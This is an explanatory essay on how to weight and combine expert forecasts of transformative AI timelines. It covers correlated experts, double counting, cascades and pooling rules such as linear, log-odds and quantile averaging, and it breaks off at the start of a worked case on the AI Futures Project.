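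A consultant can ask a panel of engineers to take a test before a study, but well-known AI researchers usually won't take one for somebody else's timeline. A forecaster can instead apply the method to ranges the researchers have already published, though few have published enough.

### Epoch AI's weights

Most people who build a deference model set the weights by judgment. Epoch AI did this openly in an early 2023 review of ten forecasts of transformative AI or AGI, five from explicit models and five from individuals or groups. Eight staff members rated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and how likely each individual or group was to be well calibrated. Epoch scaled each person's ratings to add up to one within each category, then averaged them across the eight people.

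The table gives the weights for the individuals and groups. Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records in forecasting contests.

| Forecast | Average weight | Range among staff | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14–0.40 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05–0.47 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02–0.25 | 2060 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 0.08 | 0.01–0.18 | 2059 |

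The combined median was 2045, and the weights made little difference to it. Giving all five forecasts equal weight would lower the chance of AGI by 2050 only from 57% to about 53%.

The weights mattered much more for the models, which disagreed by centuries. Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's biological anchors model half the weight on average, and the combined median was 2089. With equal weights, the chance by 2100 would be about 44%, so the median would fall after 2100. The staff also disagreed most about the weight for biological anchors; one gave it 0.14 and another 0.83. Epoch AI warned readers not to take the weights too literally and said they didn't necessarily match what its staff believed after considering everything.

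The staff rated sources one at a time, which made it easy to miss what the sources had in common. Cotra based her forecast on an updated version of the biological anchors model, and Epoch AI noticed that people who liked the model also tended to give her forecast more weight. Samotsvety had chosen its members partly for their success on Metaculus. Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models in the other half of the review. The staff did not lower any weights to account for these overlaps. Epoch AI also left out forecasts that had been explained less fully, including Kokotajlo's, so his forecast got a weight of zero without being rated.

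### How many independent experts a group is worth

Statisticians have a way to measure how much shared evidence reduces the value of a group. Suppose $n$ experts are equally accurate, with typical error $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of an average is the sum of all the individual variances and of the covariances between each pair, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$, so the average has variance

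$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

The average of $k$ independent experts of the same accuracy would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Five experts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. As $n$ grows, $k$ approaches $1/r$, so any number of experts with that correlation is worth at most about 1.7 independent ones.

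| Number of experts | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.6$ | $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived results of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) wrote in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* that an extra correlated expert adds "usually very little". Jacobs (1995) found in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that groups of experts who give probabilities lose value in the same way.

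The limit exists because each expert's error has a personal part and a part that the whole group shares. Averaging cancels the personal parts but not the shared part. If five researchers all rely on benchmarks that exaggerate how useful AI is, a sixth who relies on the same benchmarks will be wrong in the same way. When each expert's typical error is five years, the average of five independent experts has a typical error of 2.2 years. If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average has a typical error of 4.1 years.

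Consulting fewer people can therefore be better, even if each one is slightly less accurate. Two independent forecasters beat the five correlated ones as long as their typical errors are no more than about 16% larger.

Nobody can measure $r$ for forecasts of TED-AI, because there are no outcomes to compare them with. In recent years the same developments have surprised many experts, which suggests that $r$ isn't small. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value, since at any correlation between 0.4 and 0.8, five experts count as between one and two independent experts.

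### Double counting

Deference makes correlation worse in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose researcher A forms an independent impression $a$. Researcher B's independent impression is $b_0$, but B respects A and reports the average of the two, $b = (a+b_0)/2$. A forecaster who gives A and B equal weight gets

$$\frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{1}{2}a + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b_0}{2} = 0.75a + 0.25b_0.$$

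The forecaster meant to split the weight evenly, but A's evidence has three-quarters of it.

The forecaster may have absorbed A's view too, perhaps from years of reading A's blog. If the forecaster puts weights $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_0$ on A, B and their own view, and $d_B$ and $d_0$ are the shares of A's view already inside the other two, then A's real weight is

$$w_A + w_B d_B + w_0 d_0.$$

If the forecaster gives A, B and their own view one-third weight each, but half of B's view and half of the forecaster's come from A, then A's total weight is two-thirds. Suppose A's probability for TED-AI by 2030 is 60%, B's independent impression is 20% and the forecaster's is 10%. Averaging these three numbers gives 30%. But because B and the forecaster have each already moved halfway towards A, B reports 40% and the forecaster thinks of 35% as their own view. The average of 60%, 40% and 35% is 45%.

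Giving A more weight can be reasonable. B may have deferred because B knows A's work well and has good reason to trust it, which is evidence in A's favor. The problem is that the forecaster gave A two-thirds of the weight unintentionally and would probably describe the result as three people's opinions.

When deference runs in both directions, the average can look fine while the disagreement disappears. If A and B each report halfway between their own impression and the other's report, their reports settle at

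$$a = \frac{2a_0+b_0}{3}, \qquad b = \frac{a_0+2b_0}{3},$$

where $a_0$ and $b_0$ are their independent impressions. The average of the reports equals the average of the impressions, so nothing has gone wrong there. But the gap between them is only a third as large. Two researchers whose own evidence points to 2030 and 2045 would report 2035 and 2040, and someone reading them would conclude that experts roughly agree.

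### Deference cascades

Deference can also stop new evidence from reaching anybody. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In a simple version of their model, people decide in turn whether a claim is true. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They can also see what earlier people decided, but not their clues.

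The first person follows their own clue. The second person follows theirs if it agrees with the first person's decision, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both say that the claim is true. Their two decisions are stronger evidence than the third person's single clue, so the third person says "true" whatever their own clue suggests. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third decision and is in the same position as the third, so they also say "true", as does everyone after them.

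By the time ten people have decided, a cascade has almost certainly begun, and it settles on the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. If 101 people had revealed their clues and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong less than one time in 10,000. Each person in the model does the best they can with what they can see and isn't trying to fit in, but a hundred people agreeing provide only about two people's evidence. Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, people may abandon it after one piece of public evidence or one announcement by somebody better informed. The economists' examples include doctors who routinely removed children's tonsils until the 1960s, with little information beyond what other doctors did. Anderson and Holt later produced cascades in a laboratory, including some that settled on the wrong answer.

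AI timelines fit the model only partly, because people can publish probabilities, which reveal much more than a yes or no. If everyone reported an exact probability, and everyone knew how the others had reached theirs, a reader could work out each person's clue and no cascade would start. The model fits better when people send cruder signals, such as saying they have "short timelines" or leaving a job to work on AI safety. With published numbers, the likelier problem is double counting, because readers can see the probability but not how much of it came from someone else.

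### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this with numerical estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everybody's estimates for the last two. In every round they earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

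The students' answers moved closer together when they could see what others had said, but the centre of the group hardly became more accurate. The truth therefore ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer starting from the middle had to include about one more person's answer on each side before the included range contained the truth. The students nevertheless became more confident.

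Farrell objected in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), and he had a point, because the individual students' estimates did improve. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Reply to Farrell* (2011), accepted this and said that it was bound to happen. For any set of estimates,

$$\text{average squared error of individuals} = \text{squared error of the average} + \text{variance of the estimates}.$$

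If forecasters converge and their average doesn't change, the individuals must become more accurate on average. Suppose three forecasters give 2030, 2034 and 2044 for a milestone that arrives in 2040. After talking, they change their answers to 2035, 2036 and 2037. Their average squared error falls from 51 to 17, so each of them may feel that the conversation was worthwhile. But the average forecast is still 2036, and the range no longer includes 2040. Someone who will consult only one of them is better off doing so after they talk, but someone who will combine all three gains no accuracy from the conversation and loses useful information about how uncertain they were.

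Later studies found that influence sometimes improves the group's average too. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that this can happen when everyone is connected to the same number of people. When a few members have far more influence than the rest, the group's accuracy depends on how accurate those few are. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that concentrated influence tended to help when some first estimates were wildly high and to hurt otherwise.

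Clarke's survey suggests that influence over timelines was concentrated in a handful of people, so on Becker's account the accuracy of the group's forecast depends heavily on whether those people are right. Timelines also have a long tail, because some people expect AGI in a few years and others in a few centuries. According to Almaatouq and colleagues, concentrated influence can help in such cases by keeping a few extreme answers from distorting the average. But a forecaster can get much of this benefit without any social influence by using medians or averaging the logarithms of the waiting times. In the Zurich experiment, the plain average of the first guesses about the number of murders was 838 and the average on a logarithmic scale was 174, compared with a true number of 198.

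### Reducing the overlap

The simplest remedy is to collect people's views before they see each other's. Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, used to show users other people's estimates before they posted their own. It then worked with researchers to run experiments in which those estimates were hidden. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the site found the blind forecasts "unequivocally better" and changed its design in 2015. The researchers had data from 2,516 users on 2,147 earnings announcements. These were short-range forecasts, but people who publish AI timelines can copy one another just as easily as Estimize users could.

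Anyone who works on AI has already seen the well-known timelines, so the best option left is to ask for their independent impressions. The forecaster should ask without giving their own date. The Fuqua School of Business describes an experiment in which people wanted a second opinion on the height of a building, and 40% chose a question that included their own estimate. Most of those who wanted to look competent did this. Soll suggests telling the other person that you have an answer in mind but want to hear theirs first.

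A forecaster who can consult only one expert should usually prefer that expert's all-things-considered view to the expert's independent impression, because the all-things-considered view includes what the expert has learned from others.

Another remedy corrects for shared information after people have answered. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for two numbers: their own best estimate, and their guess at the average of everyone else's. The second number leans toward what everybody knows, because people can't see one another's private evidence. In the simplest version of their method, which they call pivoting, the forecaster moves the average estimate, $\bar{x}$, away from the average guess about others, $\bar{g}$, by the distance between them:

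$$\bar{x} + (\bar{x} - \bar{g}) = 2\bar{x} - \bar{g}.$$

Suppose ten researchers have all read a report that points to 2032, and each also has private evidence, which points to 2038 on average. If each trusts the report and their private evidence equally, their estimates average 2035. This gives the report half the weight, although it is only one of eleven sources. Each researcher is then asked to guess the others' average estimate. They know the others have read the report, and their best guess at the others' private evidence is their own estimate, so their guesses average 2033.5, halfway between 2032 and 2035. Pivoting adds the 1.5-year gap between the average estimate and the average guess to the average estimate, which gives 2036.5. If all eleven sources are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the ideal answer is about 2037.5, so pivoting corrects more than half of the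 error.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* describes three experiments in which this simple version could significantly outperform the plain average. But it needs answers that most researchers have never given, and it depends on people being able to judge what others think. If everyone expects others to share their view, as the most worried participants in the 2022 tournament tended to, $\bar{g}$ equals $\bar{x}$ and pivoting changes nothing. If people misjudge others in some other way, pivoting can move the forecast in the wrong direction.

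For most forecasters, the most practical approach is to group experts by the source of their evidence, assign a weight to each group, and then divide that weight among its members. Suppose there are five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, and one equally accurate outsider whose errors are independent of theirs. The best weights give 40% to the outsider and 12% to each of the five, while equal weights would give the outsider 17%. If each expert's error has a variance of 1, the variance of the combined forecast's error is 0.50 with equal weights, 0.405 with the best weights, and 0.42 if the forecaster gives half the weight to the group and half to the outsider. The even split between group and outsider is almost as good as the best weights, and it doesn't require knowing the correlation.

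Someone who weighted Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo equally in 2022 gave three-quarters of the total weight to what Clarke classed as one cluster. Weighting the two clusters equally would have given Kokotajlo half and each of the others a sixth. Those groupings are now four years old, so a forecaster should redo them for the question they are forecasting. People belong in the same group if one discovery would show all of them to be wrong. Forecasters who shortened their timelines because of METR's November estimate form one group for that part of their forecast, even if they have never met. Colleagues may belong in separate groups if they rely on different evidence.

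Good evidence should get more weight, but it doesn't get better when five people cite it. Giving less weight to each expert who shares evidence is therefore reasonable even when they agree because the evidence is good, though it can look unfair to them. The more serious risk is that a forecaster mistakes eccentricity for independence and gives half the weight to someone who merely disagrees with everyone. The weights should also depend on accuracy. If the outsider's typical error is twice that of each of the five, the outsider's best weight falls from 40% to about 15%, slightly less than an equal share among the six.

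## Combining the views into one forecast

Once a forecaster has estimated the experts' views and set the weights, they can combine them into one forecast in several ways. The policy analyst averaged the probabilities and got 35%. Other rules can produce very different answers from the same views and weights, especially when the experts disagree widely, as they do on AI timelines.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

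Statisticians call the analyst's weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. A *log-odds pool* averages the logarithms of the odds and then converts the result back to a probability. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ and $w_i$ are each person's probability and weight, with the forecaster included.

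Suppose three researchers give a milestone probabilities of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.01 of arriving by 2030, and the forecaster gives it 0.40. Their weights are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The linear pool is

$$0.3(0.80) + 0.2(0.50) + 0.1(0.01) + 0.4(0.40) = 0.50.$$

The four log-odds are 1.39, 0, −4.60 and −0.41, and their weighted average is

$$0.3(1.39) + 0.2(0) + 0.1(-4.60) + 0.4(-0.41) = -0.21,$$

which converts to a probability of 0.45. The researcher at 1% causes the gap, as the table shows by varying only that answer.

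| Third researcher's probability | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 51% |
| 1% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 34% |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |

In the linear pool, lowering one researcher's probability from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the combined forecast. In the log-odds pool, the same change by someone with a tenth of the weight can lower the forecast by 11 percentage points, and a probability of zero from that person makes the combined forecast zero. This much influence is reasonable if the researcher can tell a one-in-a-hundred event from a one-in-ten-thousand event, but few people who forecast AI have shown that they can.

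When AI Impacts reanalysed its survey of AI researchers, some respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in nearly every year. A single 0 or 1 overrides every other forecast in a log-odds pool, so AI Impacts couldn't use that method without capping the extreme answers. Capping them at about 10% and 90% gave roughly the same results as a plain average of probabilities. That cap is severe, since the survey had asked some respondents for the years in which their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

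There is also a more principled argument for the linear pool, from *Average probabilities, not log odds*. In its example, someone hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. The log-odds pool gives 3.2% and the linear pool 5.5%. If each expert is equally likely to be the one to believe, the probability of the event is half of 10% plus half of 1%, and any other figure would be inconsistent with that assumption. The argument is weaker if both experts know something useful, because then the question is no longer which of them to believe.

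### Averaging dates

A timeline has a probability for every date, so there are two directions in which to average. Picture each researcher's timeline as a rising curve, with dates along the bottom and probability up the side. The linear pool averages the heights of the curves at each date. *Quantile averaging* goes across instead, and averages the dates at which the curves reach a given height:

$$Q(u) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(u),$$

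where $Q_i(u)$ is the date by which expert $i$ thinks the milestone has probability $u$ of having arrived. With $u = 0.5$, this is just the average of the experts' medians.

Suppose two equally weighted researchers have lognormal timelines, meaning their distributions are bell-shaped on a log scale. One has a median of 2 years and the other a median of 20, and both have a standard deviation of 0.8 on that scale. The table gives each percentile in years.

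| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 0.7 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Second researcher | 7.2 | 20 | 56 |
| Linear pool | 1.0 | 6.3 | 39 |
| Log-odds pool at each date | 2.7 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Quantile averaging | 3.9 | 11 | 31 |
| Quantile averaging of log waits | 2.3 | 6.3 | 18 |

The linear pool has a median of 6.3 years because the first researcher gives the milestone a 92.5% chance of arriving by then and the second gives it 7.5%, which average to 50%. Its 10th percentile is 1.0 years, when the first researcher's probability is 20% and the second's is close to zero. Quantile averaging gives a median of 11 years, the midpoint of the researchers' medians of 2 and 20, and a 10th percentile of 3.9 years, the midpoint of their 10th percentiles of 0.7 and 7.2.

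The two forecasts differ enough to change a decision. The linear pool gives a 35% chance that the milestone arrives within three years, while quantile averaging gives 5%. Someone told only that both forecasts "average" the same two researchers couldn't tell that they differ this much.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the two methods always have the same mean, which here is about 15 years, and that quantile averaging always gives the narrower distribution. The variance of the linear pool has two parts:

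$$\text{variance of linear pool} = \text{average variance of the experts} + \text{variance of their means}.$$

Quantile averaging leaves out the second part, the disagreement between the experts. If the second researcher moved every date in her timeline a century later, the quantile average would move fifty years later but be no wider than before.

Averaging dates also works badly when a few people give extremely distant ones. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times or taking the median respondent reduces this distortion. With a large group, the result is also the same whether one takes the median date or the median probability. With three or four experts, though, the median can discard most of what they said.

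### Matching the rule to the disagreement

The experts might disagree because they have different pictures of how the world works, or because each has made a noisy estimate of the same thing. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend the linear pool in the first case and quantile averaging in the second. They tested this advice using four models of simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. In one test, two models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it doesn't. If immunity lasted, there could be at most 1,000 cases in a year. If it wore off, the disease either died out after 500 to 1,000 cases or persisted and caused 1,500 to 2,000.

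Quantile averaging produced a peak between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, which neither assumption made likely, and the linear pool scored better in 84% of the simulated outcomes. But the forecasts of the worst week differed mainly because the models used different transmission rates, and for those forecasts quantile averaging scored better 54% of the time. That rose to 71% when the true rate was the average of the models' rates and the differences between them were therefore noise.

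Evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better on professional economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, reports that Busetti found it better than both linear and logarithmic pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. Roger Cooke, whose method for weighting experts by test questions came up in the last section, found evidence against quantile averaging. His paper *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (2022) compared the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered questions with known answers. The quantile average's accuracy score fell below 5%, the usual threshold for rejecting a forecaster as badly calibrated, in 28 of the studies, compared with two for an equally weighted linear pool.

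Cooke's result is less one-sided than those counts suggest. On a combined score that also rewards narrow ranges, quantile averaging scored 0.14 on average and the linear pool 0.15. Quantile averaging gave narrower ranges, but they were much less reliable. Only about a quarter of Cooke's individual experts passed the 5% threshold, and a linear pool's wider ranges help when individuals are overconfident.

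When the individual forecasts are well calibrated, the extra width makes the combined forecast worse. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) cites Hora's proof that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, because it is too wide. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, compare several corrections for forecasting the first hard freeze of a Norwegian autumn. These corrections have extra settings that the forecaster estimates from past forecasts and outcomes, which is possible for autumn freezes but not for TED-AI, because it has never arrived. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) suggests a compromise, averaging at an angle between the two directions, but the forecaster still has to choose the angle.

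For AI timelines, the linear pool is the better default. A researcher who expects AI research to automate itself and one who expects bottlenecks disagree about how progress will happen, so their forecasts aren't noisy estimates of the same date. If one of them is right, the milestone will probably arrive either in a few years or in a few decades, and a forecast concentrated between those dates would be wrong in both cases. It would also understate the chance of an early arrival, which is often what people are preparing for.

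Differences among like-minded researchers may well be noise, so a forecaster can average quantiles within each group and use a linear pool across groups. Suppose three people who expect AI research to automate itself have medians of 2, 3 and 4 years, and three who expect bottlenecks have medians of 15, 20 and 25. Quantile averaging gives the groups medians of 3 and 20 years, and a linear pool then combines the two groups' forecasts. If the choice of rule would change what the forecaster does, it is worth calculating the forecast both ways and finding out whether the disagreement is noise or comes from different models.

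### Opinions as evidence

All of these rules are shortcuts. The decision analyst Peter Morris set out a more complete approach in 1974, in which an expert's opinion is a piece of evidence like any other. The forecaster starts with a probability for a claim $H$, hears an expert say $q$, and applies Bayes' theorem:

$$\frac{P(H \mid q)}{P(\text{not } H \mid q)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(q \mid H)}{P(q \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

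The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how likely the expert was to say $q$ if $H$ is true with how likely she was to say it if $H$ is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and a researcher then says 60%. The forecaster thinks the researcher is three times as likely to say this if the milestone will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds therefore rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. A second researcher also says 60%. If her evidence is separate and just as informative, the odds rise to 9:4, or 69%, which is higher than any weighted average of the three forecasts. But if she mostly repeats the first researcher, her opinion might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 instead of 3, and the forecaster should end up at 47%.

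The Bayesian approach also accounts for researchers' habits. A researcher who has always predicted rapid progress would probably say 60% whether or not the milestone will be reached, so the forecaster updates very little when she does. If she said 10%, that would be strong evidence that it won't be reached. A pool with fixed weights gives her forecast the same weight in both cases.

The likelihoods that a Bayesian approach needs are hard to find. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* gives this as the reason people prefer pools in practice, even though Bayesian methods are the theoretical standard. With several experts, the forecaster needs to know how likely each combination of answers would be, including how the experts' errors are correlated. For TED-AI, no record exists from which to estimate this, and a forecaster who makes up the likelihood ratios can get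 almost any answer. The approach is more useful as a check on a pool, because it makes the forecaster ask whether an expert's opinion would have been different if the milestone were further away.

### When agreement should count for more than the average

The combined forecast in the Bayesian example was higher than any individual's, and counting cases shows why this can be right. Suppose two researchers are estimating the chance that an AI company will meet its next deadline. Both know about the same ten past deadlines, of which companies met two. Each also knows about ten others that the other researcher doesn't, of which companies met six. Each researcher has therefore seen companies meet 8 of 20 deadlines, and forecasts 40%. Someone who knew about all 30 deadlines would have seen companies meet 14, and would forecast 47%.

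The average of the two forecasts is 40%, which is too low because it counts the ten shared cases twice. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, give the correct rule for a model of this kind. Here it is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.40) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.40) - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) = 0.47,$$

where 0.20 is the rate in the shared cases. The shared information gets a negative weight, which removes the extra copy.

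Forecasters call this kind of adjustment *extremizing*, or moving a combined probability further toward 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

$$t(p) = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a},$$

which multiplies the log-odds by $a$. They offer two explanations for why an average might need it. One is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a person's mistake can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by dozens, so the average will be below 99%. Taking the median avoids this, and averaging log-odds arguably does too. The other explanation is that sensible people hold back when they think they are missing information. If they are missing different things, the group knows more than any of its members and needs less caution, and this affects the median as well.

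Baron and colleagues fitted $a$ to forecasts of about 80 international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For people who rated themselves more expert on a question, the best values were 2.43 for the mean forecast and 1.78 for the median. For the less expert, they were 3.08 and 2.34. Extremizing the experts' mean improved its Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.187 to 0.148. The researchers measured this improvement on the same questions they used to fit $a$, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cautions that having to choose $a$ gives the forecaster one more number to get wrong.

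Moving the average forecast away from 50% can also be wrong. Satopää and Ungar (2015) instead move it away from the forecasters' shared starting point, and *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* likewise measures extremity from the base rate. If two researchers began with the same probability, found independent evidence, and both ended at 60%, Dawid and colleagues' formula multiplies their final odds together and divides by their starting odds. The combined forecast is 90% if they started at 20%, 69% if they started at 50%, and 36% if they started at 80%, because in the last case both found evidence against the milestone. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* made the average *less* extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data, and did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

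Extremizing a whole timeline would be risky. If a forecaster applied Baron and colleagues' formula to every date with $a = 1.78$, the median would stay the same, but a 10% chance would become 2% and a 90% chance would become 98%. The forecaster would then be 96% confident in what had been an 80% interval. That might be justified if the experts had a lot of separate information, but five timelines researchers probably provide only as much information as one or two independent ones. Baron and colleagues also warn that overconfidence can remove or reverse the need for extremizing. Nobody knows the right base rate for TED-AI by 2030, so it also isn't clear which direction is more extreme.

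A small adjustment is easier to justify when people reach similar conclusions from different evidence. If a specialist in chip supply and an economist who studies research productivity both shorten their timelines without having read each other's work, the forecaster can reasonably move a little further than their average.

### Why one can't fully trust two experts and also average them

A forecaster can't plan both to adopt the probability of whichever expert they hear from first and to average the two after hearing from both. Suppose researchers A and B will each give SAR either a 40% or a 60% chance of arriving by some date. A says 60%, so the forecaster moves to 60%. If B then says 60%, the average will be 60%, and if he says 40%, it will be 50%. The forecaster's probability can fall but can't rise. A forecaster who expects this should already be below 60%, unless they are certain that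 B will agree.

The general proof in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* is short. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two experts' probabilities, and let the plan for a disagreement be the average $\alpha A + \beta B$, with positive weights that sum to one. If A says $a$, the forecaster's probability must equal the average of what it would be after hearing from B:

$$a = \alpha a + \beta\,E[B \mid A = a], \qquad \text{so} \qquad E[B \mid A = a] = a.$$

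The forecaster must therefore expect B to say $a$ as well, on average. The same reasoning with the experts swapped gives $E[A \mid B = b] = b$. Together these imply that $E[AB] = E[A^2] = E[B^2]$, and so

$$E[(A-B)^2] = E[A^2] - 2E[AB] + E[B^2] = 0.$$

A squared difference can average zero only if it is always zero. So the forecaster must be certain that the two experts will never disagree, and therefore doesn't need a plan to average their views.

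Dawid and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 1995. If each person is an expert in the strict sense, a weighted average of their forecasts is consistent only if they always agree or one of them adds nothing to the other. A formula that includes the shared starting probability can be consistent, but the weights can't all be positive, as in the deadlines example. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility result to a larger class of pooling rules and consider several ways around it, including imperfect trust.

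For AI timelines, the practical approach is to trust each researcher imperfectly. A forecaster who plans to average A's and B's probabilities, and has heard only A's 60%, should move to the average they expect to reach after hearing from B. If B is equally likely to say 40% or 60%, that expected average is 55%. So a forecaster who reads one researcher's new timeline should estimate what the others would say before changing their own forecast, instead of adopting the new number and moving back as others respond. The alternative is to rank the experts, defer completely to the top one, and use the rest only to guess what she thinks. That is also consistent, but no timelines researcher has a track record that would justify it.

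The result shows that someone who fully trusted each expert and reasoned perfectly would not arrive at a linear pool, but it doesn't show that averaging is a mistake. Averaging is a rule of thumb for people who only partly trust the experts and can't work out the likelihoods, which describes nearly everyone forecasting TED-AI.

### Adding a model and an intuition

Many forecasters also have their own model, such as an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, and an intuition about whether to believe it. Dawid and colleagues suggest that a person with private information should treat themselves as one more expert. The model and the intuition should then share the weight given to the forecaster's own view, rather than each counting as a separate expert.

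In the first example, the forecaster's 40% might have come from averaging a model's 30% with an intuition of 50%. The forecaster's total weight of 0.4 would then be split equally, with 0.2 for each. A forecaster who looks at the model first can easily count it twice. If seeing 30% pulls the intuition from 50% to 40%, averaging the two gives 35%, and the model has three-quarters of the weight instead of half. Writing down the intuition before running the model helps prevent this. A forecaster who has already seen the output can use the adjusted intuition as their whole view and leave the model out of the pool.

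Experts' views can also affect the forecast through the model's inputs. Kokotajlo set one input partly by deferring to two researchers, so a forecaster who did the same and also gave those researchers a weight in the pool would count their views twice. The cleanest solution is to run the model with one's own guess for that input. If that guess is worthless, the forecaster can keep the value based on the researchers' views and reduce their separate weight.

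Double counting can also build up over time. If the policy analyst takes her 35% as her own view a month later and pools it with the same two researchers' forecasts, she gets 42.5%. If she does this again the next month, she gets 46%. She has learned nothing new, but if she keeps doing this, she will end up deferring completely. To avoid this, she has to record her independent impression and start from it each time, changing it only when she finds new evidence or arguments.

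### Uncertainty about what the experts think

When forecasting a single probability with a linear pool, a forecaster who is unsure what an expert would say needs only the average of the possible answers. Suppose the third researcher in the first example is equally likely to say 1% or 30%. Using 15.5% gives 52%, the same result as calculating the pool for each possibility and averaging.

This doesn't work for the log-odds pool. Putting in 15.5% also gives 52%. But the pool would be 45% if the researcher said 1% and 54% if she said 30%, and those average just under 50%. The forecaster has to calculate the pool for each possible answer and then average the resulting probabilities. Averaging probabilities is right at this last step, whatever rule combines the experts, because the researcher has only one view and the forecaster doesn't know which it is.

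With whole timelines, simulation is easier than algebra. For a linear pool, each run has three steps:

1. Pick one person at random, with a chance equal to their weight.
2. Draw a median for that person from the range of medians they might give.
3. Draw an arrival date from a timeline with that median.

The median of the final forecast is the date by which the milestone has arrived in half of the 100,000 runs, and the other percentiles work the same way. If the forecaster is picked in step 1, step 2 is unnecessary because they know their own view.

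Some timelines, like LEAP's, leave a chance that the milestone won't arrive this century. A run can end in "not by 2100" and count as later than every date before then. When a simulated autumn ends before the first hard freeze, Cunen and colleagues similarly record only that the freeze comes later. Quantile averaging has no good way to handle such outcomes, because it can't average a date such as 2035 with "never".

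Uncertainty about what the experts think may matter less than the disagreement between them. The linear pool of the two researchers with medians of 2 and 20 years had an 80% interval from 1.0 to 39 years. If the forecaster were as unsure of both medians as of Vera's, the interval would run from 0.9 to 43 years. When the experts are that far apart, asking either for a more exact date would barely change the forecast. The forecaster would learn more by finding out why they disagree.

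## A worked case: the AI Futures Project in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasters publish only their final dates, so readers can't see where they deferred or how much deferring changed the forecast. The AI Futures Project also published many of the inputs to its forecasts of December 2025 and April, August and November 2026. In August, Kokotajlo gave both his own estimate of one input and the value he used after deferring to two other researchers.

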